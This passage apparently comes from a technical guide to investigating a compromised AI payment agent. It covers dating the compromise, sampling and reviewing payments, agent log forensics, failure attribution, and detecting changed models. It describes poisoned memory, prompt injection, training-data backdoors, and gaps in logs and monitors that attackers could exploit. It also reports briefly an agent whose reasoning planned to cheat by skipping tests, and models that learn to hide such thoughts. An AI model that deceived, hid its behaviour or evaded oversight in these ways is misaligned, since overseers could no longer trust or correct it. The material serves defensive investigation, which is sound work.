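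The rule assumes that missing any affected day does the same harm. It also depends on the model used to calculate the probabilities, and that model can make a date look more certain than it is.

### Where the dating model breaks down

The investigators assumed they knew the new rate, but in practice they won't know it. Xie and colleagues describe two remedies. Investigators can use the rate that best fits the data for each possible date, or they can average over many rates. *Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) gives a simple example with both rates unknown, using yearly counts of named Atlantic storms from 1851 to 2015. If the company estimates the rate this way, the range of likely dates will often be wider than in the table.

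Payments to newly changed accounts may also not be independent. When a supplier group moves to another bank, twenty accounts may change on the same day, and a model that assumes independent events will treat those changes as very strong evidence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a language model's interactions depend on one another because context and feedback carry over, and that monitors should look for a change in behaviour given what came before. The article sets out a research programme and includes no experiment. The company could reduce the problem by counting each supplier group once.

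Investigators can build predictable variation into the normal rate, such as a rise in account changes at the start of each month. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) models counts this way, with a known pattern from day to day and an unknown multiplier that applies after the change. It also extends the model to several change-points, which would be useful if the operator updated the agent during the suspect window.

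A real change in an agent's behaviour may not be a sign of compromise. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists changes of vendor, configuration and search index among the causes of drift. Investigators should therefore compare the estimated date with the change log. If a new version of the model went live on day 40, they have a cause to examine, but they don't yet know whether it was malicious. The paper also gives the example of an attacker who gradually feeds an agent biased phrasing, in which case there may be no single day of change to find.

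The choice of measure can mislead too. If investigators try fifty measures after the complaint about day 52, one will probably show a jump by chance. It is safer to choose a few measures based on what they know about the suspected attack, and to report even those that show no jump.

A compromise may also leave the chosen measure unchanged. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that tests for drift in an agent's outputs are necessary but insufficient, and proposes also monitoring the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The paper treats this text only as a proxy for the agent's hidden reasoning, which may be wrong even when the written reasoning is stable.

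### Compromises that act rarely or wait for a trigger

Suppose the compromise alters only 30 of the 30,000 payments, spread evenly over the sixty days. That is one every two days, and it raises the average number of payments to newly changed accounts from 5 a day to 5.5. The expected evidence is now

5.5 × ln(5.5/5) − 0.5 = 0.024 nats a day

Sixty such days give about 1.45 nats of evidence, or a likelihood ratio of about 4. Investigators who started out 50% sure that a change had happened would end up only about 80% sure. With the same alarm threshold of 5.9, CUSUM would typically take around 240 days to raise an alarm.

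Dating the change is even harder. If investigators place the onset twenty days too early, the evidence for that date falls by about 0.5 nats on average, but chance alone typically shifts it by about twice as much. The most probable day is therefore a poor guide to the true onset, and investigators have to rely on the hard bounds and on what they can learn about the cause from the logs.

More data helps if the company has it. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see on a graph. CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations. When they lowered the threshold to detect it sooner, CUSUM gave a false alarm long before the shift. A plant controller with fast sensors may collect 60 observations in a second, but the company needs two months if it counts once a day. The company could look for a measure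 that distinguishes altered payments from sound ones more clearly, such as the number of payments to accounts that the supplier does not recognise.

Investigators must also allow for the gap between the onset and the first altered payment. If a compromise alters payments at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance that it alters none in the first d days is e^(−rd). If it alters one every two days on average, there is a 95% chance that the first altered payment comes within six days. If it alters one a month, the 95% period is about 90 days, which is longer than the whole suspect window. Even if the company knew for certain which altered payment was the first, it would know the onset only roughly.

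The formula doesn't apply to a compromise that waits for a trigger. A poisoned memory might affect only invoices above $50,000, and the agent might not receive one for months. A change-point would then show when the trigger appeared, which may be long after the agent wrote the memory.

### How many payments to check

When the onset remains uncertain, the company may have to consider all 30,000 payments, but it may not have to examine each one. Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* notes that ISO 15189 calls for laboratories to re-examine "relevant" patient samples, which need not mean all of them. The US rule requires the laboratory to evaluate every result since the last acceptable run, which is not the same as repeating every test.

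A random sample can show whether a large problem exists. Suppose the compromise altered a fraction p of the payments. The chance that one randomly chosen payment is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident to degree c of catching at least one altered payment, the company needs this chance to be no more than 1 − c. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c for n gives

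n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident of finding at least one altered payment, the company must check 299 payments if the compromise altered 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it altered 0.1%. The sample size is roughly 3 divided by p, the fraction of payments altered. Auditors use the same reasoning, which the US Government Accountability Office's guide *Statistical Sampling* covers in a section on discovery sampling. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* agrees with the formula, giving an upper limit of 1.0% on the error rate for a sample of 300 with no errors. The limit rises to 1.6% with one error and 2.1% with two.

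Ordinary audits allow far more errors than this company should. The inspector general's office of the US housing department uses a tolerable error rate of 5 to 10% when it chooses a sample size (HUD OIG, 2011). At 90% confidence, the formula gives a sample of 45 items for a 5% rate and 22 for a 10% rate. In the example, a 5% error rate would mean 1,500 altered payments.

A sample can look clean even when some payments were altered. If the company checks 299 payments and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that the compromise altered less than 1% of the total, but 1% is 300 payments. If 30 were altered, a sample of 299 has a 74% chance of missing all of them. A sample of 3,000 would very probably include at least one, but it would contain only about three, and the company would still have to find the rest.

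Sampling is more useful for testing the estimated onset. In the case where the rate doubled around day 40, the company can review everything from day 38 and take a random sample of the 18,500 payments before that. If it finds an altered payment in the sample, it knows the onset was earlier and extends the review.

The formula assumes that the company draws the sample at random and that the checker recognises every altered payment in it, but checkers can miss some. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, notes that evaluating a sample concerns only whether errors are likely to be in it, not how the auditor treats them. If the checker catches only 95% of altered payments, the company can replace p with 0.95p, which increases the sample needed for a 0.1% rate by about 5%.

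False alarms cause more difficulty. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a checker would flag about 60 sound payments in a sample of 3,000, so the company could no longer treat a single flag as proof of a problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method for herds that allows for both missed cases and false alarms. The method sets a maximum number of positive tests, and if a sample has no more than that, a vet can be 95% confident that the disease is rarer than a chosen level.

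### What a flag is worth

Suppose the company decides to review all 30,000 payments, using people, an AI reviewer or both. The reviewer catches 95% of altered payments and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, which sounds accurate. With 30 altered payments, the result is as follows:

| | Altered payments | Sound payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 30 | 29,970 | 30,000 |
| Flagged | 28.5 | 599.4 | about 628 |
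| Not flagged | 1.5 | 29,370.6 | about 29,372 |

The compromise altered only about 28 of the 628 flagged payments, or 4.5%, so treating every flag as a finding would be wrong about 95% of the time. The review is still useful because the chance that a payment was altered was only 0.1% before it was flagged, and the company now has 628 payments to check instead of 30,000, while missing only one or two altered ones.

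This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson brought to security researchers' attention in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He argued that when intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. Even if the company's reviewer caught every altered payment, the chance that a flagged payment had been altered would be less than 5%. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, that chance would be about 32%.

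In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect on detectors that read the traces of finished agent sessions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases in the eleven earlier evaluations they examined. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when they assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. At 0.1%, the rate in the running example, they calculated that only 1 alert in 250 would be real.

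The study also found that a detector's false-alarm rate varies with the sessions it checks. This one flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of the harmless ones that the benchmark included as hard cases. Hiding the names of all the tools the agent had used, to imitate a change of tools, raised the false-alarm rate across the test set from 19% to 66%. For the company's reviewer, the hard cases are suppliers who really did change banks, so a rate measured on a random mix of payments will probably be too low for them. These figures may not apply to a real company, because one of the study's two benchmarks is synthetic and neither includes an attacker who adapts to the detector. The company would be wise to test its reviewer on its own past payments.

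The probability that a flagged payment was altered also depends on its date, so a review loses information if it treats every flag alike. In the case where the rate doubled around day 40, the compromised controller altered about 5 of the 500 payments each day after the onset, or 1%. A flagged payment from day 50 then has about a 32% chance of having been altered. For a flagged payment from day 38, the chance is about 6%, because there is only a 14% chance that the onset had already happened by then.

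A second check can make a flag much more reliable. If another reviewer with the same accuracy checks the 628 flagged payments and makes independent mistakes, it will flag about 27 altered payments and 12 sound ones, so a payment that both flag has a 69% chance of being altered. But two reviewers who read the same log may make the same mistakes, such as believing a false reason that the agent recorded for a payment. The second check should therefore use different evidence, and calling the supplier on a known number is better than reading the log again.

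### Sorting payments before the review

The company can make the reviewer's flags more reliable by first separating the payments most at risk. Over the sixty days, about 300 sound payments went to newly changed accounts. If all 30 altered payments did too, 9% of the 330 payments in this group are altered. The same reviewer would flag about 28 altered and 6 sound payments, so about 83% of the flagged payments would be altered. Even if the false-alarm rate were three times as high, the share would be about 61%. The gain depends on knowing how the compromise works. If it also inflated amounts or paid false invoices, those payments would be among the other 29,670, so the company still needs to sample that group.

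It should also sort by consequence. Thomson Reuters' *Sample and test options*, the documentation for an audit program, describes testing every significant or unusual item and sampling only the rest. For an AI controller, a consequential decision is one that could do great harm or that the operator will soon be unable to correct. The paying company would look first at large transfers that the bank can still recall. The benefits office would start with refusals that left somebody without income, and the waterworks would start with any dosing setting still in force.

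Reviewers can simply rank decisions by multiplying the probability that each one is bad by the harm that reversing it would still prevent. A payment with a 5% chance of having been altered and $20,000 still recoverable scores 1,000. A payment with a 50% chance and $500 recoverable scores 250, so reviewers check it later even though it is ten times as likely to have been altered. An attacker who knows the rule could keep every theft small, which is another reason to sample low-ranked payments.

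### How sure to be before reversing

Let p be the probability that the compromise altered a particular decision, given all the evidence. H is the harm that reversal can still avoid if the decision was bad, and C is the harm of reversing a sound one. If the operator leaves the decision in place, the expected harm is pH. If it reverses the decision, the expected harm is (1 − p)C. Reversal is better when

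pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H)

Suppose reversing a diverted payment would recover $9,000, and reversing a sound one would cost $1,000 in fees, delay and damage to an honest supplier. Reversing a payment is then worthwhile only if the chance that it was diverted is above 1,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. A flagged payment has a 4.5% chance of having been diverted, which is below the threshold. Reversing all 628 flagged payments would avoid about $257,000 of harm and cause about $599,000.

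H covers only the harm that reversal can still prevent, so it usually shrinks with time. If the thief has withdrawn all but $500, H is $500 and the threshold rises to 67%. If nothing can be recovered, H is zero and reversal is never worthwhile, though the operator may still owe compensation. The method of reversal, whether a cancellation or a compensating action, affects both H and C.

The company can investigate a flagged payment further before deciding whether to reverse it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, analyzed the equivalent problem for doctors, who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test first. They derived two threshold probabilities and showed that testing is the best choice when the probability of disease falls between them.

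Suppose a call to the supplier costs $50 and always establishes whether the payment was altered. Calling is better than leaving the payment alone if 9,000p is more than 50, so when p is above about 0.6%. It is better than reversing the payment straight away if 1,000(1 − p) is more than 50, so when p is below 95%. The company should therefore call about a flagged payment with a 4.5% chance of being altered, and about every payment to a newly changed account, where the chance is 9%. It should not call about all 30,000 payments, because that would cost $1.5 million and, at an average chance of 0.1%, prevent at most $270,000 of harm.

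In practice, calls take time and don't always settle the matter, and the money may move while the company waits. A temporary hold on the funds, if the bank allows one, can keep H from shrinking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a related problem with computer security alarms, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as an option between the two.

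The main objection to this rule is that C and H are often guesses, especially when the harm is a month without benefits or a lost business relationship. The company can try a range of values. If C could be anywhere from $500 to $3,000, the threshold lies between 5 and 25%, and a flagged output with a p of 4.5% falls below that whole range. If the range included p, the operator would need better evidence or a better estimate of the harm.

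The rule also adds up harms that fall on different people. The company gains when it recovers stolen money, but an honest supplier bears much of the cost of a mistaken clawback. A manager who counts only the company's own expenses could easily set C too low. Contracts and the law may also rule out some reversals, whatever the result of the calculation. A benefits office, for instance, may have to hear from a claimant before it takes back a grant.

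Finally, the rule treats each decision separately, although one compromise may have affected many of them. If calls to three suppliers show that the same false memory diverted all three payments, p rises sharply for every other payment that relied on that memory. The company should then recalculate before making the next call, and may be justified in reversing some payments it had decided to leave alone.

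## Experiments on reconstructing an agent's actions from its records

Investigators trying to date a compromise or separate sound payments from altered ones need facts from the agent's records, such as when it wrote a note to memory and which payments relied on that note. Researchers have recently tested how well people, programs and language models can recover such facts. Most of these experiments use simulated tasks, and each covers one part of the work.

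### What an agent leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine and can send emails, control a browser and change files. They installed it on a Linux virtual machine and carried out a series of known actions, saving an image of the whole disk after each one. A program compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes anyway, opened the remaining files, and checked their contents against the known actions. An investigator can then look for the same traces on a machine whose history is unknown.

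The session transcript is the richest source. It holds the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning the model's provider returned, and every tool call with its arguments. Each call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match the two. If the paying agent kept such transcripts, the company could find the call that sent the day 52 payment and read back to the invoice or note that preceded it. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file and removes it from an index, so the conversation may still be on the disk.

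Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's evidence into five groups:

| Group | What it can tell investigators | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent arrived at a decision | Reasoning text in transcripts, records of a change of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings and their backups, instruction files, credentials |
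| Knowledge and recall | What the agent had learned | Daily memory notes, a curated memory file, a search index |
| Communication | Who could reach the agent, and what each side saw | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs and their run histories |

They then sorted the evidence from two earlier forensic studies, of the multi-agent framework AutoGen and of ChatGPT's mobile app, into the same groups. All of it fitted, but the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning text and no structured record of actions. Its investigators had not looked for either, and AutoGen's developers had dropped runtime logging. How much investigators can reconstruct of an agent's past therefore depends heavily on the product.

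The settings backups and memory files are probably the most useful records for dating when a compromise began. OpenClaw keeps earlier copies of its settings file, each with the time of its last change. An investigator can use the latest copy from before a suspect payment to see roughly which settings were in force at the time, and compare successive copies to see what changed.

The memory files are plain text, one for each day's notes. When the agent edits a file with its own tools, the transcript keeps the new text, so an investigator can rebuild earlier versions and find the session in which the agent wrote a false note. This doesn't work if a person edited the file directly. A line in memory that can't be traced to a recorded tool call would suggest that someone (perhaps only the user) changed the file without using the agent's tools, or that part of the transcript is missing.

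An agent may also act when nobody has asked it to. OpenClaw stores the definition of each scheduled job and a history of its runs, which lets investigators identify actions triggered by a schedule rather than by a user's request. If a person did approve an action, investigators should check what that person could see. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final text and hides the reasoning and the details of tool calls, so a clerk who approved a payment may have seen only a one-line summary of it.

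A transcript can label text as coming from a user when a model wrote it. When OpenClaw hands a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript marks the main agent's instruction as coming from a user. The same can happen when a conversation becomes too long and the software replaces its older part with a summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 such replacements in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software stored the model's summary as a user message. The summary can repeat text from a malicious document, so an investigator who trusts the label might conclude that an employee ordered a payment the employee never mentioned.

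### Records that disappear

OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which list the tools the model could use and record when each tool call started and ended. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. Investigators can make this check even without a tamper-evident log, but they have to do it quickly because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. The company in the running example stopped its agent on day 60, so with the same retention period it could check the last day's transcripts but not the one from day 52.

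The deletion runs when OpenClaw starts or when somebody changes its logging settings. Restarting the agent to see how it behaves may therefore destroy the log, so an investigator should copy the log first.

A more serious gap is that OpenClaw does not save the full text it gives the model. It assembles this context from instructions, memory files, tool descriptions and earlier messages, any of which may have changed by the time an investigator looks. There is sometimes a report of which files went into the context, but it may describe only the latest state. The company may therefore be able to prove that a false note was on the disk on day 52, but not that the model received it.

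The same request can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so an investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that the agent scheduled nothing. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, while tool choices, reasoning and memory notes varied.

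The study covers one version of one assistant on one operating system. The researchers left out the computer's working memory and network traffic, and they did not assess how long the evidence lasts. They also knew what had caused each trace, so the study does not measure how often an investigator without that knowledge would reconstruct events correctly.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

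Investigators may want an AI system to read the records, since 30,000 payments produce a lot of text. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether two language models would claim more than the records could support.

The researchers used saved runs from AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank. In each run, they had asked an agent to do a banking task and, before each tool call, to write a short explanation and list labels, such as "in-3", for the inputs it relied on. A separate table linked each label to a stored record. From 96 runs, the researchers used a fixed rule to select 64 in which the agent had used a specific value, often an account number, in an action.

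GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the evidence and answered three questions about each case: whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The researchers sometimes withheld the table. They scored each answer twice, once against the complete record and once against what the model's evidence justified. A model without the necessary evidence was right to answer that it could not tell.

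One of the cases involves a bill. The agent opened a file containing a bill with the recipient's account number, then sent a transfer to that account and cited "in-3". The readers saw the tool log and the agent's explanation, but not the user's request, so they could not know whether the user had mentioned the account. They could establish that the bill contained the number, because the log shows the agent opening the file before the transfer. (The bank's confirmation also contains the number, but it came with the transfer and can't have been an earlier source.)

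A reader needs the table to establish that the agent cited the bill, because one row links "in-3" to the bill. Without the table, "in-3" could be anything the agent had read. Sonnet correctly named the bill both with and without the table, but it had evidence for its answer only when it had the table.

The difference matters because an investigator who sees only the answer cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one. If "in-3" had been an email from an attacker, a reader who assumed it meant the bill would have given the same confident answer and drawn attention away from the email.

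Answering the question about citations required the table in 28 of the 64 cases. These are the results for those cases, with the original labels:

| Reader | Table | Supported findings | Correctly undecided | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
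| Sonnet | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the test had counted only matches with the full record, Sonnet would have had 22 correct answers without the table and 24 with it, and the table would have seemed almost useless. Sonnet was also reading carefully, since even without the table it found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases.

The two readers made the same lucky guess in 11 cases, so agreement between two models is weak confirmation of a finding.

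Even with the table, each reader gave 15 wrong answers about citations across the 64 cases. The researchers examined these errors together with those from a version in which random strings replaced the labels, making 58 wrong answers in total. In 26 of them the reader named one record too many, and in 21 it declined to answer although the evidence was sufficient.

A simple program made no errors. It searched the earlier records for the exact value, looked up the agent's labels in the table, and reported that the evidence was insufficient when it had no table. The company therefore has no reason to prefer a language model for questions that need only matching and looking up, though such a program cannot judge whether a bill is forged.

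Yun and colleagues removed the table themselves, so their study does not show how often real operators lose this kind of information. The study covers a single simulated bank and involved no human investigators. Still, an operator can easily lose the table when exporting part of a log for an outside investigator, and can avoid this by exporting the table too.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

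A single run of an agent can have dozens of steps, and the step at which a failure becomes visible is often not the one that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the search for the cause a precise definition. Take a failed run, replace the action at step i with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from it. If the run now succeeds, the error at step i was decisive. Several errors may meet this test, and the one to find is the earliest:

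i* = min { i : correcting step i turns the failure into a success }

For example, an agent might misread a supplier's account number at step 4, enter the wrong number in a payment at step 9 and report success at step 12. Correcting the report would not prevent the wrong payment, but correcting step 4 or step 9 would. The answer is step 4 because it came first.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then had language models look for the error in each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

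Those results date from 2025, and newer models do better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three newer models using the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22 to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Newer methods improve on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reported the best step accuracy on Who&When up to then, beating the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on runs from a hand-built system and 4.40 points on runs from automatically generated systems.

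The method resembles what an investigator would do with the payment of day 52. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and goes back through the steps whose output later steps used. Then it goes forward again, and a language model notes where an error entered and which later steps passed it on or corrected it. This leaves at most four candidate steps. For each one, the model judges whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

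A model's opinion about what would have happened is weaker evidence than a rerun. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter view, stated in its title, that a rerun is necessary. But a rerun can be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues had one suitable case, in which an injected text seemed to have caused a harmful action. They ran the agent twice with the text and twice without it. The harmful action never happened, even with the text included, so they learned nothing about the text's effect.

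Some tests are easier than a real investigation. In *CoLFA* (2026), for instance, the model's prompt includes the correct answer to the task that the agents failed. The company would have similar information if the supplier had confirmed its bank details, but not for a payment that nobody has questioned.

*BLADE* (2026) describes a stricter test that withholds the correct answer and uses part of Who&When Pro, a larger dataset of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure without asking experts. The BLADE test also removes the data that would reveal where they inserted the error.

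These methods look for a mistake within one run, so they do not directly date a compromise. An agent with a false note in its memory may make no mistake in the session where it sends the money, since it acts sensibly on what it has read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest step with a deviation that led to the failure. Investigators dating a compromise need the origin, and with poisoned memory they have to trace it back into earlier sessions. They also don't know in advance which runs failed, whereas Who&When contains only failed runs.

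*StepFinder* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation, which matters in a large review. A language model only converts the text of each step into numbers, and a small trained model scores the steps. The paper reports clearly better results on Who&When than methods that rely on a language model's judgement.

Improving an agent's records may help more than improving whoever reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) introduces software that makes a record whenever text moves from one part of an agent to another, such as when a tool result enters the context, the agent saves a note, or a summary replaces older messages. Each record lists the pieces of text that went in and came out, with their sources.

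The researchers tested it on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included injected instructions, lost constraints and reused approvals. A program that followed the records backwards traced the fault to the exact step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. The figure was 16.7% with only a log of tool calls and 10.8% with a standard log of the agent's activity. When the researchers removed the fields that link each text to its sources, the 98.3% figure fell to 48.3%, a larger drop than for any other group of fields they removed.

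The 98.3% is not comparable with the results on Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to capture. Their comparison between logs is more informative, since they used the same faulty runs for each log. The records are also small and quick to write, averaging 524 bytes and typically taking less than a tenth of a millisecond each. Shah and Kathrotia leave open the problem of an attacker who steers the agent onto a channel that the software does not log.

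### Tracing an output to the text behind it

Even when investigators know which step to examine, the agent may have had fifty documents in its context. *TracLLM* (2025) uses the term "context traceback" for finding the texts in a long context that contributed most to a given output, and lists investigating past attacks as one use.

An investigator can remove each text in turn and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output. If removing one email makes the transfer to a thief's account very unlikely, that email is the most likely cause. This is slow for a long context because the model has to be run again for every removal. Asking the model to cite its sources is quicker, but the investigator then depends on the model's own account. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method based on attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each piece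 of text counts when the model processes another. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

All these methods need the context, which OpenClaw does not save. A company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't see the attention weights either. A text that contributed to an output also may not be malicious. For a legitimate payment, the main contributor should be the supplier's genuine invoice. Traceback can therefore shorten the list of documents to read, but a person still has to judge whether they are malicious.

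If the agent's memory was poisoned, the first trace may lead only to a note about the supplier's new account. The investigator then has to trace that note in the session that produced it, which may lead to an emailed invoice. Poisoned training data is a separate problem because the harmful text is not in the context.

### A language model that reads equipment logs

The waterworks has logs from pumps and sensors as well as from its AI controller. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on similar material, the error logs of devices in a simulated power grid. The logs cover 30 days and contain 18 periods with an attack and 180 without. They ran the model through Claude Code and told it which four types of attack to look for.

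In the full version, it also received example logs from another simulated grid, with the attacks marked. It had to cite a time, a device and a line of the log for each alarm. The researchers kept an alarm only if the citation matched the log.

| Method | Attacks found, of 18 | False alarms, in 180 normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 11 | 8 |
| Language model, single pass | 13 | 16 |
| Language model with a plan but no examples | 9 | 12 |
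| Language model with a plan, examples and the citation check | 14 | 5 |

The full version was the best on both measures, but it adds the examples and the citation check together, so the results do not show how much each helped. An investigator facing a new kind of attack would have no marked examples of it. The detection rate is also a rough estimate, since finding 14 of only 18 attacks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 94%.

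The model found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands to equipment, but only two of the four that altered measurements on their way to the control centre. Falsified measurements are a particular worry for the waterworks because an AI controller may respond correctly to a false sensor reading, and the decision in its own log will then look reasonable.

Shi and colleagues also damaged the logs on purpose. When they cut off a quarter of the log, the model found about 67% of the attacks instead of 78%. It abstained in 17.4% of cases instead of 4.8%, and its false-alarm rate did not rise. When they corrupted 10% of the text, the model found about 72% of the attacks, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.8% to 3.5%.

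In the test, 14 of the 19 alarms (74%) were real. But 9% of the periods contained attacks, and if only 1% did, the share of real alarms would fall to about 22%. The citations would still make each alarm quicker to check. A matching citation shows that the cited line exists, but the model may have misunderstood it.

### Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows why it acted

The reasoning in an agent's transcript may be incomplete or misleading, so it cannot by itself establish or rule out wrongdoing. Gruber and Hilgert point out that investigators see only what the model's provider chooses to return. For current Claude and Gemini models, that is a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but caution that a summary may not be faithful to the original reasoning. Even full reasoning can mislead, because other researchers have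 found that models' stated reasoning often omits cues that shaped their answers.

An agent's stated reasoning can still be revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the developer penalised such thoughts in training.

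Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the surrounding software writes the records. Yun and colleagues similarly note that a saved citation shows which source the agent named, which may differ from the one that influenced it. An attacker can also try to influence what the agent writes. Some of the injected texts in their runs included an instruction to conceal.

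An investigator can treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead and check the parts that other records cover. If the agent wrote that it used the supplier's new account because of a note in memory, the investigator can check whether the note existed and whether the agent retrieved it before paying.

The investigator should weigh the agent's reasoning by how likely each kind of agent would have been to write it. A sound agent would hardly ever write that it was diverting a payment, so such a statement, followed by the diversion, is strong evidence of compromise. The explanation "supplier's new account" should barely change the estimate in either direction, because a sound agent would write it when a supplier really had changed banks, and an agent deceived by a false note would write it too.

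The company can test whether the note caused the diversion by comparing payments to the same supplier. If the agent used the new account every time it had retrieved the note and never otherwise, that is much better evidence than the agent's own explanation. The comparison requires a record of what the agent retrieved for each payment, and the company must check that nothing else changed at the same time.

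## Experiments on telling whether the model or its data was changed

An agent's trace can look normal even when the fault lies in its model or in the documents it retrieves. For example, the paying agent might read a genuine invoice, give a sensible reason and send the money to the wrong account, with nothing in the session to explain why. Investigators then have to find out whether somebody changed the model, its training data or its document store, and when.

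### Comparing files with stored copies

If the company holds the model's files, it can start by comparing their hashes with those it recorded on day 0. A match means the files on disk are the ones the company checked. The company should do the same for the system prompt, the settings, the tool definitions and any adapter (a small add-on file that changes the model's behavior without altering its main weights).

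A match doesn't prove that the agent is using that file. An intruder could start the server from a second file and leave the original in place, so investigators should also check which file the server loaded.

If the hashes differ, investigators can use old backups to date the change. With sixty daily backups, they can hash the one from day 30, see which half of the period contains the change, and keep halving. About six comparisons will find the day, provided somebody changed the file once and left it that way. The change may be innocent, since even converting the weights to a more compact number format alters the hash.

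A digital signature also shows where a file came from. The developer signs the model with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed exactly this file. But neither a hash nor a signature shows how the model will behave. If somebody poisoned the training data, the developer signed a model that already contained the backdoor, and its files will pass both checks.

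### Testing a model through its interface

A company that rents its model can't hash the weights. It can send the same test prompts repeatedly and look for a change in the answers, but an unchanged model's answers also vary because each word is sampled partly at random. The company therefore needs a statistical test to distinguish a changed model from this normal variation.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that compares two sets of answers. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of two models. The answers were up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If answers within a set match each other more closely than they match answers in the other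 set, the models probably differ. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the gap each time.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It did much worse on the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected extra training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Being able to detect training with unrelated prompts is useful because investigators don't usually know what an attacker trained the model to do.

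Some services also return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which reveal more than the answer alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They averaged the logarithm of each token's probability over 10 requests, did the same for 10 requests to the model they were comparing, and calculated

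S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log-probability in the first set − mean log-probability in the second|

They then used shuffling to judge whether S was larger than chance would explain. They tested this method and two others on 290 altered versions of five fairly small open models.

| Method | Requests per comparison | Score | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 2,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
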